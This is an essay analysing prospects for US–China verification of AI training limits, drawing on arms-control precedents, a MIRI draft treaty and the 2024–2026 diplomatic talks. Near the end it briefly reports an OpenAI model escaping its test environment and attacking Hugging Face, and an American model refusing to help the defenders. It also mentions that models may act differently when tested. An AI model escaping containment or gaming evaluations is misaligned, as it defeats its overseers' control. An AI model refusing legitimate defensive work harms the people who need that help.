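The fourth premise equates what a government needs to know with what it will ask for. But if China demanded to inspect American data centres, it would almost certainly have to let American inspectors into its own. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the other side can use the information against it.

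In their model, one state may arm in secret, and its rival tries to find out whether it has. The first state can stay closed, leaving the rival to rely on spies and satellites, or it can open itself to inspection. The faster it could arm, and the more the new weapons would matter, the more closely the rival needs to watch. If spying is good enough, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise, they need a level of openness that satisfies the rival without making it too attractive for the rival to attack or build up its own arms. Sometimes no such level exists, and the states reach no agreement, even though one that worked would leave both better off.

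If inspections reveal nothing of military value, an agreement is always possible, however strongly one state is tempted to cheat, because inspectors can look more closely until the risk of discovery is high enough to deter cheating. Methods of checking an AI training run without exposing code, weights or other secrets could therefore matter more to an agreement than either government's opinion of AGI.

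Outsiders can misread a state's refusal to be inspected. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections, and many foreigners took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, and it obstructed inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which they could count by spying.

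Data centres are a hard case by these standards. They look alike whether they serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and software can change their use in seconds. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point by contrasting cyber weapons with warships, which are large and easy to recognise. They also expect inspections to be riskier for a state that controls its press, keeps its affairs secret and has its armed forces run the relevant sites. China does the first two, and some of its commercial data centres may also serve the army.

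The first formula can also include the harm that inspections do by exposing secrets. Suppose that a light regime detects 60 per cent of violations and does each government 1 unit of harm, while a strict regime detects 95 per cent and does 12. The chance of cheating is again 20 per cent. Each total is the expected loss plus the harm from exposure, and a government accepts a regime if the total is no more than its gain. The third government is the same as the second, except that strict inspections would do it 25 units of harm.

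| Government | L | G | Total under light regime | Total under strict regime | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-minded | 100 | 10 | 8 + 1 = 9 | 1 + 12 = 13 | Light only |
| Fearful of a rival's AGI | 1,000 | 30 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 10 + 12 = 22 | Strict only |
| Fearful and very secretive | 1,000 | 30 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 10 + 25 = 35 | Neither |

The growth-minded government would refuse strict inspections if offered them, as the inference predicts. The third government would refuse them too, although it fears its rival's AI as much as the second does. An outsider who saw only the refusal might conclude that the third government wasn't worried. So even if Beijing did ask for little verification, the reason could be secrecy rather than confidence in diffusion.

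A government can also insist on being able to detect violations without demanding much from the other side. The United States has a free press and technology companies that discuss their work openly, and Chinese analysts can learn a good deal from news reports, job advertisements and planning applications. If these sources and ordinary spying made Beijing confident enough that it would detect violations, it could leave inspections out of its proposals. Washington would find it harder to do the same, because China publishes less. In that case, the country asking for more inspections would be the one that could see less of the other's AI work, which need not be the one that feared AGI more.

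Negotiating tactics make demands even less reliable as evidence. Diplomats may ask for more than they need to have something to trade away, or propose inspections they expect the other side to refuse.

### A treaty written for extreme stakes

A draft treaty written for the American nonprofit MIRI is at the opposite extreme from the growth-minded government's light regime. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods could cause human extinction, and that even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable. The treaty would stop development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

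The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform. It measures clusters by comparison with Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Further training of existing models | Banned above 10^23 FLOP |
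| Clusters larger than 16 H100s | Only in declared sites open to inspection, with a register within 120 days |
| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice and prior approval |
| Suspected violations | Access within 24 hours of a joint decision to inspect |
| Research that makes general AI more capable | Banned, with interviews and possibly resident auditors |

These limits are very low. DeepSeek used about three times the permitted maximum to train its V3 model. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a fairly small company could own a cluster subject to inspection. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because a hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the banned amount of training.

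A growth-minded government would find parts of the draft acceptable. Firms could keep using existing models, and there are exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. But the inspections would affect much more of the economy than the ban on training would, and the burden of verification would grow as AI spread. A state that used AI in thousands of factories and hospitals would have many clusters above the limit, and it would have to declare all of them to foreign governments, even clusters that had never been used to train a model.

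In the first formula, extreme stakes don't automatically make a government stricter, because they raise the gain from an agreement as well as the loss from cheating. With a loss of 100,000 and a gain of 10, the government needs a detection probability of 0.9995. If it also believes the agreement greatly reduces the chance of extinction, it might put the gain at 1,000. It then needs only 0.95, the same as the first row of the earlier table. It might even prefer weak verification to none.

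The rival's temptation to build a superintelligence secretly is a better reason for the draft's strictness. A government certain that a superintelligence would kill its own citizens would have no reason to build one. But other governments might doubt the danger or think they could manage it, and they would see an enormous prize. Scher and colleagues assume that the parties won't trust each other, and expect each to suspect the other of hiding chips.

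Even under this regime, the United States or China could block an inspection of a site on its own territory where the other suspects cheating. Such a challenge inspection requires the consent of every member of the executive council, which would at first consist of those two countries. The other country could treat the refusal as evidence of cheating and leave the treaty, but it would still not know what was at the site. Scher and colleagues also admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

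A more relaxed government might raise the cluster limit from 16 chips to 10,000, roughly the size that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find without help. That would spare most factories and hospitals from inspection. But under the assumptions behind the draft's figures, a hidden site just below the new limit could perform 10^26 FLOP in about four months, a hundred times the draft's ceiling.

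The looser limit would also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. If that trend continued, a model that needed 10,000 chips at the start would need about 1,100 after two years and about 120 after four. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, but clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. A government that could tolerate being a few months behind would still need to tighten its inspections every year, or accept the draft's ban on research that reduces the computing needed for training.

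## What China has asked for in arms control and in AI talks

China has negotiated over weapons inspections for more than thirty years, and it has held formal talks with the United States about AI since 2024. Its record in arms control doesn't fit the inference about verification. If that inference is right, China should have demanded strict proof where a rival's cheating would endanger it, and less where cheating would do it little harm.

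### The nuclear test ban

The closest precedent for a limit on AI training is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments negotiated in Geneva between 1994 and 1996. It restricts the development of new weapons without limiting how many a country may own. Like a cap on training, it favours whoever is ahead when it begins. The United States had carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests. China carried out 45 in all, the last seven between October 1993 and July 1996, after the United States had stopped testing. China signed the treaty in September 1996.

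The treaty provides for a worldwide network of 321 stations that detect shock waves, sounds and radioactive particles. A member that sees signs of a secret test can request an inspection on the ground. The United States wanted to support such requests with its "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a country's own satellites and other intelligence equipment. China objected that only a few rich countries had this equipment and could use it to harass others. It wanted requests to be based on data from the international network, which every member could see.

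An incident in 1993 helps explain this suspicion. The United States accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of delay, inspectors searched the cargo in Saudi Arabia, with American advisers present, and found none of the chemicals, but the United States did not apologise. Sha Zukang, who handled the search for China, later led its delegation at the test-ban talks.

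But China also proposed adding satellites and electromagnetic pulse detectors to the international network, which would have made it more capable and more expensive. China wanted more shared monitoring and less reliance on American intelligence.

The two governments also disagreed about how many votes should be needed to approve an inspection. China wanted a two-thirds majority of the treaty's 51-member council, or 34 votes, and the United States wanted a simple majority of 26. They settled on 30. The final text allows a country to use evidence from national technical means, but only if it obtained that evidence in line with international law. Neither government has ratified the treaty, which is still not in force.

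Negotiators on AI could easily repeat this dispute. American officials would want to use intercepted messages and the sales records of American chip companies, and Beijing would object to opening a data centre based on evidence it couldn't examine. China now has many satellites, so it might object less to satellite images than it did in the 1990s. But AI has no equivalent of the seismic network, because a training run, unlike a nuclear test, doesn't send shock waves through the ground.

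### Chemical and biological weapons

China accepted much more intrusive rules on chemical weapons. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and international inspectors have since visited its chemical plants and other sites hundreds of times. The convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council votes within 12 hours to stop it. China worried that members would abuse this power but signed anyway, and no member has requested such an inspection.

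China had a particular reason to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which obliges Japan to destroy the large numbers of chemical weapons it left in China at the end of the Second World War. The inspections also mostly affect commercial plants, so they can expose trade secrets but reveal little about China's ability to fight a war.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits. China supported a protocol but was cautious about routine visits to its laboratories. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its biodefence programme and its companies' secrets. China still calls for a legally binding protocol with verification.

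That is a real Chinese request for verification, but Beijing has risked little by making it since 2001, because American opposition made it unlikely to be carried out. The American refusal is at least as informative, because the United States took biological weapons seriously and still turned down inspections, which could have exposed a great deal about its world-leading biotechnology industry.

### Nuclear secrecy and the 2025 white paper

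China is least open about its nuclear weapons, and it doesn't publish how many warheads it has. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that China had about 600, compared with about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. In 2020 China refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting their nuclear arsenals. Fu Cong, who then headed the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, said that China would be happy to take part if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level.

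Secrecy has a military purpose for the weaker side. A country with a few hundred warheads needs enough of them to survive a surprise attack, and an enemy that knows their number and location can plan that attack more confidently. Disclosing the same information about a much larger arsenal does less harm. Chinese officials can therefore fear American nuclear weapons intensely and still refuse the inspections that would let them count those weapons.

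The government restated its position in a November 2025 white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The paper repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first and says that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. It also says that the countries with the largest arsenals have a special responsibility to make deep cuts first. On AI, it deals mainly with military uses, and asks states to be prudent and keep weapons under human control. It does not propose limiting training or inspecting data centres.

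### What explains the record

China has accepted inspections elsewhere, so it doesn't object to all military transparency. In 1997 it agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to limit forces within 100 kilometres of their borders, exchange information and inspect each other. The table compares the five cases, and its entries on danger are rough judgements.

| Subject | Danger if others cheat | China's relative position | What inspectors could expose | China's stance |
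|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | High | Far behind in tests and, in the 1990s, in satellites | Test site and related facilities | Shared data and a high bar for inspections |
| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Large chemical industry | Mostly commercial plants | Accepted inspections |
| Biological weapons | Moderate to high | Behind in biotechnology in 2001 | Laboratories and companies | Supports a protocol with verification |
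| Border forces | High | Comparable to Russia | Troops in a defined strip | Accepted mutual inspections |
| Nuclear arsenals | Very high | Much smaller arsenal | Size and location of its deterrent | Refuses |

China's relative weakness explains this record better than the stakes do. China resists inspections most where it is furthest behind. If the stakes decided its demands, it would have pressed hardest for inspections of nuclear arsenals, and it has not. But China was also behind in biotechnology when it supported a protocol in that field.

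China's decisions to accept or refuse inspections are best explained by what inspectors would learn about China itself, as Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control would predict. China's weakness matters mainly because it makes exposure more dangerous. Five cases can't prove this, and China could have agreed to some inspections for diplomatic reasons. Still, given these cases, a Chinese refusal of AI inspections would be poor evidence that Beijing isn't worried about American AI.

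Judging by this record, China would accept checks on commercial AI systems more readily than visits to data centres that also serve the army. It would want evidence that both sides could examine, a say in approving each inspection, and larger concessions from whichever side was ahead. China's position is stronger in AI than in nuclear weapons, because its best models are only months behind the American ones. But it has far less computing power than the United States, and inspectors could reveal the exact size of the gap.

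### The AI talks of 2024

The two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation, rather than the ministry's arms control department. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists the science ministry, the NDRC, the industry ministry and the internet regulator in supporting roles.

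In Geopolitechs' view, this arrangement shows that Beijing approached the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations, much as it had used earlier climate talks. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected strongly to American restrictions, including export controls on chips. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a harsher account from four unnamed attendees, who recall the Chinese side dismissing American concerns about runaway AI as academic. This would fit the inference, because officials who considered the danger theoretical would be unlikely to ask for inspections to guard against it. But the account is anonymous and describes a meeting two years earlier, and Chinese officials have since spoken much more seriously about losing control of AI.

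In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, a point both governments included in their accounts of the meeting. The statement was useful as a principle, but it set no limit on AI training and included no way to check compliance. Inspectors could not tell from counting missiles whether a commander was relying on advice from an AI system.

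Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), wants to build on the Lima statement. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), he suggests persuading other nuclear powers to adopt the statement's principle and then extending it to other strategic weapons. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes instead that China and the United States break decisions down into steps, look for risks at each step and agree on red lines.

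### Beijing, May 2026

The Geneva dialogue ended after the American government changed in 2025. Donald Trump and Xi revived it at their Beijing summit in May 2026, but their governments described the result differently. On 19 May the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two leaders had held constructive discussions on AI and agreed to launch a government dialogue. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, so the American account came from interviews.

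Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails but that it was hard to set them "when we are competing with each other". His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. He said the United States could hold these talks because it was ahead.

Neither description involves checking what the other government trains. Bessent's aim would apply more to how companies protect and release their models. It could affect China more than the United States, because Chinese companies publish open models that anyone can download. A restriction on releasing models would be fairly easy to verify, since published models are visible, but it would not limit models kept secret.

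AI was also less prominent at the summit than the headlines suggested. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that neither side's readout explicitly mentioned the competition over technology. The Communist Party was more enthusiastic the following month, when a *People's Daily* commentary described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, according to Tian's *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

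Asia Society says the results have been modest partly because, in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models often lack authority, and the agencies with authority lack the expertise. The American centre for testing AI relies on voluntary agreements with companies, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator. An official who wanted to demand inspections would therefore struggle to say which agency should carry them out.

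### Washington, September 2026

AI came up again on 20 September, during trade talks in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan. This was the most specific proposal either government is known to have made.

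Xi visited the White House a few days later. Both governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due by the end of November, and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses the term "Super Intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) uses "AI", and lists the agreement alongside outcomes such as cooperation on drugs and the loan of two giant pandas.

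The commitments in the two texts are almost identical, so the difference in names is weak evidence of what either side demands. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

The definition matters in cases like one two months earlier, when an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Graylin and colleagues, defenders used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after an American one refused to help. It is hard to say whether the September agreement would have required Washington to call Beijing, or how soon.

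The channel could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it depends on each side's willingness to report. A country that had secretly exceeded a training limit would not report it. Verification is meant to catch such violations, and neither announcement provides for it.

Chinese officials described the agreement broadly. The New Indian Express's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of using the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. In Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026), Wang defines fairness between the countries partly as not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". He was describing the whole relationship, including trade, though the phrase could also reflect worry about an American AI monopoly.

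On 28 September a reporter asked China's Foreign Ministry whether the bilateral dialogue with the United States would be enough to govern AI worldwide. The ministry said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel but would keep talking to Washington, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, by contrast, warned against letting dialogue drift towards "global governance".

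### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They had differed in much the same way in September, judging by The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

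Bessent told CNBC the next day that both leaders had agreed that AI should not be able to take major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is broader than the Lima statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear weapons. But neither side explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

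Even basic terms need clearer definitions. A human could be "involved" by choosing each target, or by pressing a button once to approve a thousand targets chosen by software. Verifying either kind of involvement would be difficult, and it would be impossible until the two governments agreed on which they meant.

The same week, Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin announced agreements on energy and nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). China had refused three-way talks on limiting arsenals in 2020, so its participation could be a step towards such talks. But governments can also reduce nuclear risks with hotlines and advance notice of missile launches, neither of which requires China to reveal how many warheads it has.

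The public accounts of the AI talks can be compared directly:

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Checks on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over nuclear use | Human control over nuclear use | None sought |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Guardrails; keeping models from non-state actors | A government dialogue on AI | None sought |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel | None sought |
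| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in military decisions | AI always under human control | None sought |

China's conduct is thus consistent with the inference, but so is that of the United States, whose president openly says he is trying to win an AI race. No meeting produced a proposal to limit training, so neither side had a limit to verify. The public record of the talks therefore doesn't show how much proof China would want if a limit were proposed, though private proposals could change this assessment.

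Xi asked for stronger safeguards in general, which Trump resisted. This is slight evidence that Beijing cares about powerful AI. But a government risks little by asking for controls it expects the other side to refuse, as with the biological weapons protocol.

### What China wants on chips

China has been much more specific about chips and sanctions. Its objection to export controls in Geneva was official. The more detailed requests come from people whom Alvin Wang Graylin met at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and he ranks them by how often and how strongly they came up:

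1. Remove Chinese companies from American sanctions and export-control lists. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against their own listings.
2. Let Chinese companies use TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips. They thought this more achievable than access to the most advanced chipmaking machines.
3. Allow joint investment in the United States and in AI infrastructure in developing countries.
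4. Agree to mutual restraint in business competition, with Beijing pressing its own exporters to compete less aggressively.

Nobody asked for Huawei's removal from the lists, because the company has accepted that its listing is permanent. Tariffs had also become a lesser concern. None of the requests involved access to American data centres or information about American training runs.

This supports the inference better than the official readouts do, because people listing what they want from Washington could easily have mentioned its frontier models. Still, most of Graylin's contacts appear to work in business, technology or policy, and a Chinese intelligence officer might give a different list. Companies that can't buy enough chips also have a reason to put chips first, whatever they think about American AI.

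Export controls already limit Chinese training, and Washington imposed them without Beijing's agreement. From China's point of view, a treaty that capped training while leaving the controls in place would restrict it twice. Beijing might therefore accept a cap only if the controls were eased, and inspections could help it get that relief by showing that the chips weren't going to forbidden uses. Nobody in Graylin's account proposed such an exchange.

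Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants, calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks. The test it describes is whether Washington actually lets Chinese companies buy the chips it has approved.

The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report that the United States had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. But the American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, and sellers to give the American government a share of the revenue. According to the analysis, this increased Chinese fears of tampering and hidden access, and China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair access to the market.

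In November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was building its own chips. He also said that Washington had curtailed Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. So the American government was tightening its limits on Chinese computing while the two presidents were discussing safeguards.

The Chinese government is suspicious of American hardware. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. China would raise the same concern about backdoors if a treaty relied on monitoring devices from an American supplier, even if it badly wanted American data centres monitored too.

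The move to Chinese chips also makes future checks harder. Nvidia, an American company, has a record of its sales to Chinese companies, but when they buy from Huawei instead, only Chinese firms and officials may know how many chips they have. Export controls may have slowed Chinese training, but they also reduce what outsiders can learn about it.

### Dong Ting's case for adversarial verification

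The strongest Chinese argument for verification comes from a scholar, Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua's CISS, who published *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* in August 2026 (Dong, 2026). Dong first complains that American institutions largely write the standards for judging American models, and that access to the most advanced systems depends more on political alliances than on safety records. Dong adds that terms such as "frontier threshold" describe real dangers but can also be used to justify shutting out competitors.

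Dong is equally sceptical of China, arguing that an open promise of safety, "however sincere it may be", offers Washington little reassurance without outside checks. Dong thinks cooperation should come before trust, the reverse of what diplomats often recommend. Cold War governments used satellites, seismic sensors and inspections because they didn't trust each other.

Dong proposes several kinds of evidence:

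- Independent testers would examine a model before release for skills such as writing attack code, spreading dangerous knowledge and deceiving people.
- Systems would keep records, protected against tampering, of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did.
- Mathematical proofs could show that some AI-written code does what its developer claims.
- Cryptography could prove to outsiders that something had happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

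The last of these addresses the fear of exposure that best explains China's record in arms control. If inspectors could confirm a fact without learning secrets, Beijing would have less reason to refuse them. But the techniques are still immature, as Dong acknowledges, and governments would also have to trust the equipment that produced the proof.

Dong wants verification to be adversarial, meaning designed on the assumption that someone will try to cheat. Arms control treaties already assume this about states. AI models are also opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test, so a single certificate isn't enough. The checks must be continuous, independent and jointly designed.

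Dong, who shares Beijing's economic outlook, praises Xi for linking AI safety with prosperity and argues that tests by outside parties can turn safety spending into an investment with demonstrable value. This is almost the opposite of what the inference would lead us to expect. A country that hopes to sell AI around the world has a commercial reason to want trusted tests, because foreign customers may not accept its word. An economic view of AI could therefore increase the demand for verification.

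Dong's proposals concern what models can do and how people use them, but not how to check a limit on training. They include no ceiling on compute and no search for hidden data centres, so a government could follow all of them for its public models while training a forbidden model elsewhere. Protected records might be extended to training jobs, but only at sites that inspectors knew about.

### How other Chinese experts see it

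Dong's view is not official policy, and other Chinese specialists are more cautious. Dong would use verification to make up for missing trust, but Sun, a colleague at CISS, lists both verification and the lack of strategic trust as obstacles to deeper cooperation on military AI. Sun recommends starting with less sensitive subjects and strengthening agreed principles before attempting substantive military talks.

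Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* collected other experts' views around the May summit. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and proposed exchanges on testing methods, joint exercises and channels for reporting incidents. She was especially worried that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack.

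Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incident reports, model evaluation and "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. She insisted on reciprocity and said China would not accept a passive role in compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. Her objection resembles Beijing's old complaint about national technical means, and suggests that who designs the checks could matter as much as how strict they are.

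The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, warned in an essay that loss of control over AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises, a more serious view of the danger than appears in the economic documents. It argued that only China and the United States had the capacity and influence to lead the world towards an effective governance system. Concordia's summary includes no proposal from the think tank for inspecting training.

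As these experts have shown, Chinese specialists can discuss catastrophic risk and even intrusive checks in public, but that doesn't mean officials agree with them. Given the regulators' focus on information control, Graylin expected proposals about cyberattacks and biological weapons to be better received than ones about losing control of AI. Several people also told him they doubted the United States would honour an agreement.

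One proposal that Graylin heard in Shanghai would need much less than Dong's system. It drew on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for the American and Soviet navies to avoid dangerous encounters. For AI, the two governments would use the same definitions of incidents, reporting forms and thresholds for seriousness. This could make the September channel useful, but AI officials can't see the other side's training runs the way naval officers could see its ships.

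Disputes over distillation show how accusations could go unresolved without evidence that both sides accept. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation on an industrial scale to copy American models. Beijing rejected the claim, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The *Yinhe* dispute also involved an accusation and a denial, but in that case there was cargo for a third country to search, and here there was none.

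### Beijing and the calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown in frontier AI development, with support from the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed laws that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

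If the Chinese government feared American AI, it would have good reason to welcome these ideas and ask how it could be sure that the companies complied. No Chinese official is known to have responded to them publicly by early December. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators had attributed Washington's interest in AI talks that summer to American fears that Beijing was gaining the upper hand.

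Chinese officials had earlier used language that would support a slowdown. MIRI quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning in January 2025 about "reckless competition among countries". In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, called for testing AI throughout its life cycle and for humans to be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Taken literally, his words would cover training. But he was setting out global principles, and didn't propose that China inspect American laboratories or let Americans inspect its own.

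Beijing may not have responded because no other government had made it an offer. Amodei was proposing American laws, and the Trump administration opposed international regulation. Chinese officials may also distrust any slowdown that American companies propose while they are ahead. If Congress passed such laws, Beijing would learn something about American training from testing reports and public disputes over enforcement, without a treaty or any inspections in China.
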